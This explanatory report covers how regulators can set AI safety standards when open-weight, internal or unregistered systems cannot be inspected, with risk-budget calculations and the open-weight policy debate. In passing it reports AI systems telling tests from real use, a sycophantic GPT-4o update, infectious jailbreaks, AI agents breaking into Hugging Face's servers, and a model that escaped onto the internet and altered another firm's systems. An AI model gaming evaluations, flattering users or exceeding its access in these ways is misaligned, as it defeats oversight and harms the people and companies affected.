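# Safety standards when some AI systems cannot be inspected or tested

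## Which AI systems regulators cannot inspect or test

Governments have begun to write safety requirements for the most capable AI systems. These requirements work only if someone can check whether a system meets them, and outsiders cannot check many systems. Some run on private hardware, some never leave the organisation that built them, and some are unknown to the regulator. Regulators therefore have to decide how to set rules for the systems they can check when there are others they cannot.

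One model can fall on both sides of that line. The Chinese developer Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It then offered wider access, including through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send inputs and receive outputs over a network while the model stays on its host's machines. Finally, it published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, for anyone to download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, presents this sequence as an example of careful release.

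A regulator's chance of checking a model depends on where it runs, even if the weights are identical. When GLM-5.3 runs behind Z.AI's API, the company can see requests come in, and a regulator can ask for the records or query the model itself. If someone else downloads the model and runs it on their own server, only they can see the requests or query that copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers a host loses over every downloaded copy: monitoring usage, limiting its rate, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. A developer can also run its own model in-house, where staff use it to write code or do research and customers have no access.

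A *model* is the program that training produces, in practice its weights and the code that runs them. A *deployment* is a model that someone has put to use, including inside the company that built it, so one model can have thousands of deployments. A *safety standard* is a requirement a system must meet. California's and New York's 2025 laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) require published safety frameworks and regular reports, but the reasoning is easier to follow if the standard is a maximum probability of serious harm per deployment per year.

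There are three main ways to check compliance. *Evaluation before release* means testing a model before the public can use it. *Inspection* means having an outsider examine a system, and the records and practices around it, at a chosen time. *Monitoring in use* means continuing to observe what a deployment does, either directly through its records or indirectly through adverse-event reporting, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends for harms that appear only in practice. A deployment is a *monitored system* if the regulator, or an evaluator acting for it, can check whether the deployment complies. Otherwise it is *unmonitored*, even if the law applies to it.

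### What each kind of access reveals

Documents are the most limited form of access a developer can give. Under the California and New York laws, large developers must send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that regulators don't receive the underlying test data and can't independently verify the summaries. Documents are more useful when combined with other evidence. For instance, if a model fails to answer a dangerous question, an evaluator who has read its system prompt (the host's standing instructions) can better judge whether the model lacks the knowledge or is following an instruction not to answer.

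Black-box access lets an evaluator put questions to a model through an API and read the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes its practical limits. Evaluators can test only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on their skill at eliciting the model's capabilities. If they have only the public version, filters may hide what the model can do, and rate limits may keep the sample too small. A developer can reduce the filtering problem by providing a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. But even unlimited queries give no information about what other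 people ask the model.

For that the regulator needs logs: records of requests and outputs, the system prompts in force, and traces of the tools an AI agent called. Logs can show how a deployment behaved on a given day and who was using it, if the host kept that information. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) places them at a middle, "grey-box" level and gives as the typical holder a business that deploys another company's model. An external regulator who arrives after an incident typically has inputs and outputs only, and needs the holder's cooperation for anything more. (Other authors, among them Charnock and colleagues, use "grey-box" for a partial view of a model's internals, which is a different thing.)

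*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access as access to a model's weights and internals. With it, evaluators can test a model much more thoroughly, by watching its internal activity as it works and by training it further to see which capabilities emerge. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that questioning the model had not revealed. Developers worry about theft, but they can let evaluators run many of these tests on the developers' own servers. Weights hold no record of use, so evaluators cannot learn from them what people have done with the model.

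Auditors who work on site can examine the organisation as well as its AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists staff interviews, observation of meetings, walkthroughs that trace a workflow from start to finish, and computing records that an auditor can compare with what the company declared. These methods are probably the best chance of finding a system that the company left out of its paperwork, but they don't guarantee it. At high levels of assurance, an auditor has to confirm that nothing material is missing, a difficulty that Brundage and colleagues call the "completeness problem". American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, but none of the AI laws and bills that Kwon and Casper reviewed in January 2026 required anything comparable.

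Evaluators need enough time at every level of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. An evaluator with a week can run existing tests and find obvious faults, but will seldom have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

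### Four ways a system escapes scrutiny

A regulator enforcing a limit on a deployment's yearly risk has to know what the system can do, which safeguards restrain it and what people use it for. To add up the risk from all deployments, the regulator also has to know how many copies are running. Which of these facts the regulator lacks depends on why it cannot inspect or test the system.

| Kind of system | Capability | Safeguards | Use | Number of copies |
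|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight copy on private hardware | Testable for the published model, missing for altered copies | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Closed system with no outside access | Missing, unless the same model is also on offer elsewhere | Missing | Missing | Missing, though the holder may know |
| System nobody has registered | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| System whose test results do not carry over to use | In doubt | In doubt | Available from the host's logs | Available from the host |

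**Open-weight copies.** Anyone with the hardware can test the published model, but regulators can lose track of it once it is downloaded. The new holder can retrain the model, connect it to tools, pass it on or remove its safeguards, and need not tell the developer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. That figure shows wide interest but does not measure deployments, since one download can end up on a hundred machines and another may never run. Developers also cannot recall downloaded copies. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI could restore the earlier version because it hosts that model itself, and it did so, but it cannot do the same for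 downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b.

Hardware requirements somewhat limit who can run open-weight models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running DeepSeek v3, then among the strongest of these models, took eight specialised processors costing about $256,000, not including the servers. It also noted that a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, a sister model, could run on a personal computer. Regulators might hope to find the owners of the expensive hardware, but they have little prospect of finding everyone who runs a small model on a laptop.

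**Closed systems with no outside access.** The clearest case is internal deployment, in which a developer makes a system available only within its own organisation. Official secrecy also keeps regulators out of military systems, private property rights keep them out of models that customers run on their own premises, and limits on jurisdiction keep them out of systems in foreign countries. On-premises systems can be the easiest of these to assess, because the supplier may sell the same model through an API. The regulator can then test the model's capability through the API, and lacks only information about the customer's safeguards and use.

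A public AI product leaves evidence whatever its maker discloses, because users complain, researchers run tests and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment produces none of these signals, so regulators cannot reliably work out which systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Testing the public version of a system is a poor guide to the internal one, because companies often run helpful-only versions internally and may give them permissions no customer would get, such as reading proprietary code or launching training runs. Companies can also change an internal system week by week, with no release date to prompt outside examination. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) want developers to report on governance, as well as on the capabilities, usage and safety mitigations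 that outsiders lack information about.

Regulators do not know to ask about **unregistered systems**. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need information about a system's training and capabilities to establish that the law covers it, but often cannot compel that information until they know the law applies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill, would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to approach. Registers can help, although New York's covers developers and not the systems they run internally.

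**Systems whose test results do not carry over.** All testing assumes that a system's behaviour under test is informative about its behaviour in use. Where that assumption fails, a regulator may learn little even with every form of access. Tse and colleagues, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) held that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, which now looks too confident. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares the danger to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. It also calculates what a clean run of 1,000 tests shows about a system that is equally likely to be sound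 or faulty. If a faulty system misbehaves at random on 1% of tasks, the clean run brings the odds of a fault below 1 in 20,000. If a faulty system can recognise every test and behaves well throughout, the odds stay even. This problem can affect any system, including those that count as monitored.

Open-weight models and internal systems pose nearly opposite problems for regulators. A university, a rival or a government laboratory can examine an open-weight model with deeper access than official evaluators usually get to a closed one, but still not know who is running it or why. It is therefore fairly easy to check a rule about what an open-weight model can do on the day of release, but nearly impossible to check a rule about how it is used. With an internal model, the developer can log every request its staff make while the state remains unaware that the model exists. A regulator could check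 either kind of rule for an internal model, provided the developer cooperates or the law gives inspectors access.

Regulators can respond to these gaps in four broad ways. One is to regulate only the systems they can monitor and ignore the others when setting the standard. A second is to impose one stricter standard on all monitored systems to compensate for the risk from unmonitored ones. A third is to treat any uninspected system as unsafe until its holder shows otherwise. The fourth is to extend inspection to more systems.

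## How unmonitored systems enter the calculation of a standard

Unmonitored systems can still cause harm, so a regulator that wants to keep total harm below some level has to allow for them. The obvious way is to demand more of the systems it can check. A simple calculation shows how much more, but the result depends heavily on how harm adds up. Extra risk from unmonitored systems can be a reason to tighten the standard, no reason to change it, or even a reason to relax it.

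### A budget for serious incidents

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI deployments and its regulator can monitor 800 of them. The regulator will accept a total of one serious incident a year from all 1,000, which is its *risk budget*. It divides the budget equally, so each deployment must keep its annual probability of a serious incident to 0.001 or less. The 800 monitored deployments just meet this standard, but the other 200 each have a probability of 0.003. These figures are illustrative.

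Write p for the annual probability at a monitored deployment and q for the probability at an unmonitored one. The expected number of incidents in a year is then:

800p + 200q = 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4

That is 0.4 over budget. The regulator has no way to lower q, so it needs a value of p for which 800p + 0.6 = 1:

p = (1 − 0.6) / 800 = 0.0005

This is the *uniform tightened standard*. For a budget B, M monitored deployments and U unmonitored ones, the general formula is p = (B − Uq) / M. In the example, the monitored deployments must be twice as safe as before because of risks other people are taking. If the regulator ignored the unmonitored systems when setting the standard, it would divide the whole budget among the 800 monitored deployments and set p = 1/800, or 0.00125. The country would then expect 1.6 incidents a year.

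The formula gives no achievable standard if the unmonitored systems are risky enough. At q = 0.005, they alone produce one expected incident a year, which uses up the budget, so p would have to be zero. No working system has zero risk, so the regulator could meet its budget only by shutting down all 800 monitored deployments. Above 0.005, even that would not be enough. Even at q = 0.0045, the monitored deployments would have to be eight times safer than the original rule required. Adding unmonitored systems has the same effect as raising q. If q stays at 0.003, 334 unmonitored systems are enough to use up the budget.

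American water law contains a working version of this calculation. Under the Clean Water Act, states work out how much of a pollutant a river or lake can take and still meet its quality standards, and then divide that amount among the sources. EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the equation:

TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS

The first sum is the allowance for "point sources" such as wastewater treatment plants, which need permits. The second covers natural background pollution and all other sources, such as runoff from fields. MOS is a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. If the AI regulator held back a margin of 0.1 incidents, its tightened standard would fall from 0.0005 to 0.000375.

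A state may give permit holders a looser limit because it expects pollution from runoff to decrease, but it must provide "reasonable assurance" of that decrease. Without that assurance, permit holders must make the entire reduction, as Keehner (2012) reminded EPA's regional offices in *Supplemental Information for Reviewing Reasonable Assurance in TMDLs*. EPA withdrew its approval of Vermont's plan for Lake Champlain partly because the plan lacked this assurance. Keehner also suggested checking whether a plan allows the state to reopen permits and impose stricter limits if the promised reductions do not happen.

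Strict permits have not been enough to clean up the water. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that the Act's goals would probably not be met unless its approach to nonpoint pollution changed, because EPA and the states offer only voluntary incentives to reduce it. Water regulators have an advantage over an AI regulator because they can sample the river and estimate how much pollution comes from sources they have never inspected.

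AI regulation has no comparable risk budget for a whole country. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes one for a single AI system, with separate allowances for its datasets, hardware and models, and requires total risk to stay within their sum. Even numerical limits on individual AI systems are rare. Frontier developers more often use capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards once a model can do some dangerous task, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that limits on risk itself are uncommon in AI. Other industries do set such limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), aviation allows failures that would prevent safe flight and landing a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour, and the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Limits per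 flight-hour or per plant do not cap total risk, however, because twice as many flights at the same standard mean twice the expected accidents.

### Weighing compliance costs against harm

A fixed budget treats 0.99 expected incidents as acceptable and 1.01 as unacceptable, whatever it costs to get from one to the other. Economists would usually have the regulator weigh the two costs against each other. Let c(p) be the yearly cost of keeping one monitored deployment at probability p, which rises as p falls. Let D be the damage from the expected total of incidents, T = 800p + 200q. The regulator then chooses p to minimise:

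800c(p) + D(800p + 200q)

At the best value of p, a small change in p makes no difference to this sum, so its derivative is zero: 800c′(p) + 800D′(T) = 0. Dividing by 800 and rearranging gives:

−c′(p) = D′(T)

The left side is the cost of preventing one more expected incident by making monitored systems safer. For instance, if it costs a deployment $1,000 to lower its probability of an incident by 0.00001, the industry pays $100 million per expected incident prevented. The right side is the harm one more expected incident would do. The regulator should tighten the standard as long as prevention costs less than the harm, and stop when the two are equal.

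In this condition, q appears only inside T. Unmonitored systems therefore affect the best standard only if their incidents change how much harm a *further* incident would do. A large q is alarming in itself, but it does not determine whether the monitored systems should face a stricter rule.

### Three ways harm can add up

Suppose that keeping the probability at p costs each deployment $100/p a year. A probability of 0.001 then costs $100,000 a year, and a probability of 0.0005 costs $200,000. Like the rest of the example, these costs are illustrative.

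In the simplest case, each incident does the same harm, say $100 million, however many others there are. The cost of preventing one more incident, −c′(p), is 100/p², which equals $100 million when p is 0.001. So 0.001 is the best standard whatever the value of q, and a regulator that ignored the unmonitored systems would still choose it. Tightening the standard to 0.0005 would cost the 800 deployments another $80 million a year and prevent 0.4 incidents, worth $40 million. The net loss would be the same whether the unmonitored systems were causing 0.6 incidents a year or six.

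Many AI harms are roughly like this because they fall on separate victims. A patient who follows dangerous advice from a chatbot is no worse off because another chatbot misled someone else. Quite large disasters can also be like this. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a catastrophe as devastation of some specified severity, and gives billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples. A second disaster of that size would usually be about as bad as the first.

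Tightening the standard makes more sense if harm grows faster than the number of incidents, as it plausibly does with cyberattacks on hospitals. Neighbouring hospitals can take in patients after one attack, but not if attackers have disabled them too, and the specialists who restore the systems can only be in one place at a time. Suppose the harm from a further incident is $100 million multiplied by the expected total T. If the unmonitored systems were perfectly safe, the best standard would be about 0.00108. With q at 0.003, it is about 0.00088, because the unmonitored systems already strain the same emergency services, which makes each incident prevented at a monitored hospital system worth more.

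Even so, the best standard makes up for only part of the unmonitored risk. In this example, the 200 unmonitored deployments add 0.6 expected incidents, and the stricter standard removes about 0.16. An even stricter standard would impose a burden greater than the harm it prevented. Under the fixed budget, the monitored systems had to make up for all 0.6. That budget is an extreme version of accelerating harm, in which damage up to one incident does not count and damage beyond it is intolerable. Anyone who wants monitored systems to compensate in full needs a reason to think that real harm has such a threshold.

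Some outcomes are so bad that the only important question is whether they happen at all. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies one of them, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. If each deployment might independently cause such an outcome, the probability of at least one in a year is:

1 − (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰(1 − q)²⁰⁰

Here (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰ is the chance that all the monitored deployments get through the year safely, and (1 − q)²⁰⁰ is the chance that all the unmonitored ones do. With the running figures, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Tightening p from 0.001 to 0.0005 lowers it to 63%, a reduction of 12 percentage points. If the unmonitored systems were perfectly safe, the same tightening would lower the probability from 55% to 33%, a reduction of 22 points.

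Making a monitored system safer only helps if none of the unmonitored systems causes the catastrophe anyway. With 200 unmonitored systems, each with a probability q = 0.003 of causing it, the chance that none does is 0.997²⁰⁰, or 0.55, so tightening the standard is worth about 55% of what it would be if those systems were safe. At q = 0.02, that chance would be less than 2%, and tightening would achieve almost nothing. If a catastrophe cost $1 billion, the best standard would be 0.00037 with safe unmonitored systems and 0.00053 with q at 0.003, so the regulator should relax it.

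| How harm adds up | Best p if q = 0 | Best p if q = 0.003 | Best p if q = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of one incident | 0.00125 | 0.0005 | None |
| Equal harm from each incident | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Each further incident does more harm | 0.00108 | 0.00088 | 0.00078 |
| Only the first catastrophe matters | 0.00037 | 0.00053 | 0.00069 |

The different rows assume different amounts of damage, so the useful comparison is along each row and not down the columns.

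There are two reasons not to make too much of the last row. First, 55% of a very large benefit is still a large benefit. If the catastrophe were human extinction, its cost would be far above $1 billion, and the best standard would be very strict with or without the unmonitored systems. Second, the effect is large only because catastrophe is very likely in the example. If q were 100 times smaller, at 0.00003, tightening would keep more than 99% of its value. Unmonitored systems therefore give a regulator grounds to relax its standard only if it believes they are quite likely to cause the catastrophe themselves.

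The same formula also shows that a limit on each system may guarantee little about their combined risk. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe for a developer's collection of AI systems over the period of its deployment. If 800 independent deployments each had that probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 55%. Gan discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk from each frontier company at, for example, 1% a month. One company at that cap for a year would pose a risk of about 11%. Five companies at the cap would together pose a risk of about 45%, if their risks were independent. That figure excludes any rivals outside the rules, whom Gan leaves out of the model.

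### When the least safe system decides the outcome

So far each system has added its own risk to the total, but some harms depend on which system a person chooses. Someone who wants help writing malicious software needs it from only one of the 1,000 deployments, and can keep trying systems until one provides it. The level of harm then depends on the least safe system that person can reach.

Economists know this as the weakest-link case, from work on public goods, which are goods such as flood defences that benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everybody put in. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives the formula for the opposite extreme:

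X = min xᵢ

Here X is the amount the whole community gets and xᵢ is the contribution of member i, so the smallest contribution determines what everyone receives. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the idea to computer systems and explains it with a city wall. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, one builder can make up for another who does little. But if attackers can cross at the lowest point, extra height elsewhere adds no protection.

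In a weakest-link version of the running example, the larger of p and q replaces the sum 800p + 200q. With p at 0.001 and q at 0.003, the result is 0.003. Tightening p to 0.0005 costs $80 million and leaves the result unchanged. The regulator could even relax p to 0.003 without increasing this kind of harm. Varian reaches the same conclusion about effort in the weakest-link case, where neither party has any reason to do more than the one who cares least about reliability.

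Averages are also a poor guide in this case. If 199 of the unmonitored deployments each have a probability of 0.002 and the last has a probability of 0.202, their average is still 0.003 and they still contribute 0.6 to the sum, so the tightened standard in the fixed-budget calculation would not change. But a determined misuser would look for the deployment with a probability of 0.202. Varian shows that adding more parties makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because each new one may be the weakest. This applies to downloadable models too, since each altered copy that someone publishes may lack the safeguards.

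Pure weakest-link harm is probably less common than this suggests. It requires misusers to find the least safe system, have the hardware and skill to run it, and get help from it as good as they would get elsewhere. Suppose 40% of would-be attackers can manage only a public chatbot. A stricter standard for public chatbots would still constrain that 40%, however unsafe the other systems are. Varian notes that many systems mix these cases, and AI misuse probably does too. Accidents are further from the weakest-link case because people who want medical advice, for example, don't seek out the least safe system.

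### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats p, q and the numbers of systems as fixed, except where the regulator changes p. In practice, some people may move to unmonitored systems if rules make monitored ones more expensive or restrictive. The number of unmonitored systems may also grow even if the rules don't change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of checking it, so firms will increasingly find it profitable to deploy systems that nobody has verified. If this is right, a standard based on 200 unmonitored deployments could soon be out of date.

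Clymer and colleagues give the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for the overall risk from n systems that each have an independent risk p of causing a catastrophe. They call it naive, partly because developers who catch a failed attempt at catastrophe will respond. They work through the extreme case in which a developer withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one competent attempt. If attempts are independent and continue until one succeeds or is caught, the chance of success is P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 9% chance of being caught, the overall risk is 1% for a single attempt and approaches a limit of 10% as attempts accumulate, whereas under the naive formula 800 such attempts would make success almost certain.

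This correction helps monitored systems much more than unmonitored ones. If an AI agent on a private server tries something dangerous and fails, the developer may never find out and cannot withdraw the copy. The naive formula may therefore be roughly right for the 200 unmonitored deployments and too pessimistic for the 800 monitored ones. Monitoring would then have a benefit that the standard p does not capture, because it lets people learn from near misses.

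Failures can also be linked. Suppose the 800 monitored deployments all run the same AI model, and a shared flaw makes them fail together with a probability of 0.001 a year. The expected number of incidents is still 0.8, so the fixed-budget calculation does not change. But the yearly chance of any incident falls from 55% to 0.1%, and if one deployment fails, all 800 do. Linked failures are better if only the first catastrophe matters, but much worse if harm grows faster than the number of failures, as it does when hospitals fail together. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check other AI can create such links, because the checker and the system it checks may have the same blind spots.

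Links between the two groups would matter even more. Clymer and colleagues describe "infectious jailbreaks", inputs that make an AI system ignore its safeguards and pass the same input on to other systems. If these inputs spread from unmonitored agents to monitored ones, p would depend partly on q, and a deployment that met its standard in testing could fail it in use.

Finally, the regulator must estimate q without being able to inspect the unmonitored systems. If it knows only that q lies between 0.001 and 0.005, the fixed-budget formula gives a tightened standard anywhere from 0.001 (the original rule) down to zero.

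## The case for regulating only what can be monitored

A regulator that cannot estimate the risk from unmonitored systems can leave them out of the calculation and set a standard for monitored systems alone. Supporters of this approach argue that unenforceable rules burden the wrong people, that open-weight models bring large benefits, and that a company should answer only for the risks it creates.

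A regulator can leave an AI system out of the calculation for a safety standard without exempting that system from the law. For example, it can ignore private copies of a model when setting the standard for a bank's chatbot, and prosecutors can still charge someone who uses such a copy to attack a hospital.

### Rules that bind only the people who obey them

Suppose a law requires everyone who runs an open-weight model to keep its safeguards in place. A hospital, which already posed little risk, would comply, pay for the paperwork and perhaps give up a useful modification. A criminal gang running the same model on its own server would pose a high risk, but it would ignore the law and no inspector would find out.

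Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, objects that an American ban on open-weight models would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because copies spread around the world within minutes of publication. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes Peng but disagrees. He points out that governments ban guns and pirated films even though criminals break those laws. He also argues that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary businesses would not want them.

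This reply works better for large models than for small ones. Someone running a large model will probably rent the expensive processors it needs, and the cloud company can refuse to provide them. But people can share a model small enough for a laptop without any platform. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach offshore facilities, and he looks to cooperation with China to close that gap.

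Peng's objection is also weaker against rules that apply before a model is released. A regulator cannot track a model after people download it, but before release the developer holds the only copies, and the regulator usually knows who the developer is. It can enforce a testing requirement at that stage as easily as it could against a closed developer in the same country. Regulating only what can be monitored is therefore a reason to exempt the people who download a model, but not the company that publishes it.

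Defenders of a wider exemption say that testing an open-weight model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards, which is often true. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, which someone has altered to stop it refusing requests. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under that search term.

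MacCarthy answers that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, by fine-tuning them (training them further) or by distillation, which means training another model on their outputs. This comparison slightly favors open models, because the host of a closed model can watch for both and cut off the customer. A better answer is that tests can measure what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. If an altered copy could help someone make a pathogen, the developer needs to know before publication, while it can still withhold the weights.

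### Competition, research and defence

In July 2026 a large group of technology companies published an open letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. CBS News counted more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that doubts open weights can last but opposes an immediate ban, named seven signatories, including OpenAI and Meta, and counted "over a hundred others". The companies acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that prohibition was the wrong response. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still pressing lawmakers to preserve access, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

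Open models can be cheaper to use. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, so hosts compete and push the price towards the cost of computing. Open models also give companies more control. Pierre Stock, a vice president at the French developer Mistral, told reporters for CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that companies in regulated industries such as finance can use them to build security defences suited to their own needs.

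The companies behind the letter also said that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. An incident that same month supports this. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. This is good evidence that closed models can fail a defender in an emergency, although closed developers could fix the problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, disputed the companies' wider claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite "at least as likely".

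Most of these benefits are stronger reasons not to ban open-weight models than not to test them. MacCarthy calls a general ban "a terrible idea" but wants federal reviewers to assess the models. The Manhattan Institute wants American laboratories to publish capable models on a regular schedule, but only after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, the laboratories would be protected from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes prohibition and wants the government to pay for safer American open models. He also expects open-weight models to need different safety rules from closed ones.

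Testing delays releases, and a start-up that gives its weights away may struggle to pay for it. Both are good reasons to apply the requirement only to the most capable models.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Supporters of open weights often argue from *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other available tools. If an attacker can get the same help from a textbook, a search engine or an older model, blocking a new model prevents no harm. To measure marginal risk, an evaluator estimates the harm people would do with the new model available and subtracts the estimated harm they would do without it.

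The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, applied this reasoning to open weights in 2024. NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that there was not enough evidence about marginal risks either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA wanted the government to choose indicators for each risk, set thresholds and prepare responses. Officials would consider intervening once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to do this for many of the risks.

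An estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline, the tools that the evaluator assumes people already have. Suppose an open-weight model can find software flaws as well as a closed model that is already on sale. The open model adds little risk if attackers can easily trick the closed one into helping them, but a lot if the closed model's host catches and bans most of them. Two evaluators could therefore agree about what the open model can do and still disagree about its marginal risk.

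Expected releases make the choice harder. If two developers are each about to publish an equally dangerous model, each can say that its own release adds nothing because the other's model will be available anyway. Both statements are true, but if everyone accepts them, both models come out and the harm follows. A regulator with authority over both companies should reject both arguments, because it can stop both releases. If one developer is abroad and out of the regulator's reach, the other has a much better case. The regulator's baseline should therefore be what people could do with systems it cannot control. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin notes, so American developers have a serious argument, but only for models that add nothing to what the Chinese ones already offer.

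Each release can also become part of the baseline for the next. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator approves any model that adds no more than 0.1 expected serious incidents a year to those that existing models cause. The first model adds 0.1 and passes. The second adds another 0.1 and also passes, because the evaluator compares it with a world that already contains the first. Ten such releases together add one expected serious incident a year, which is the whole risk budget in the running example, although no single release broke the rule.

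A regulator could avoid this by measuring every model against the tools available on a fixed date. But that would sometimes block a model that only matches ten others already available, which has no benefit. It would be better to combine the two tests and let each release add up to 0.1, with a limit of 0.5 for all releases since the fixed date. Five releases could then use up the allowance. A sixth that only matched the existing models would still pass, but one that added another 0.1 would not. The marginal-risk argument is a sound way to judge one release, but a regulator that relies on it alone sets no limit on the total added risk.

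Astral Codex Ten argues for waiting despite this. Voters and politicians resist preparing for a disaster but react strongly after one, so a campaign for an early ban would use up political goodwill and probably fail. AI will also make terrorists' biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and the first small successful attack would lead to a ban. The post concedes that such attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so terrorists might not attempt one between the two stages.

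NTIA has observed that once a capability appears in an open-weight model, it may be impossible to remove from circulation, so restrictions work best before release. A ban imposed after the first attack would also come too late to contain the model the attacker used, because thousands of other people might already have copies.

### Answering for one's own risk

Under the fixed risk budget, monitored deployments had to become twice as safe because of systems that their operators neither owned nor controlled. Many people would find that unfair, just as most drivers would object to a lower speed limit for registered cars because some people drive unregistered ones. Economics gives the objection some support, because if every incident does equal harm, the best standard for monitored systems doesn't depend on how unsafe the others are.

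A company that relies on the principle that it isn't responsible for other people's risks must still take full responsibility for its own. These plausibly include some of the harm that others foreseeably do with a model it chose to publish. MacCarthy argues that developers should reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they make the separate business decision to release the weights.

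His example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. A rule that required tests only for closed models would cover version 1.1 and exempt version 1.2, even though Meta could restrict or withdraw only version 1.1. It would also give developers a reason to publish weights to avoid review.

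### How far law and policy adopt the view

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a fairly narrow exemption for open-source models. It applies to developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or supply information to companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

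The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act therefore waives some paperwork that publication partly replaces, but imposes safety duties on developers of the models that could do the most harm. This is much closer to MacCarthy's position than to a general exemption for systems that are hard to monitor.

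American policy has favoured open weights more strongly. In July 2025 President Trump's AI plan called for developers to make open models freely available to anyone in the world, according to Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025). In June 2026 he ordered officials to create a voluntary programme in which companies would give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

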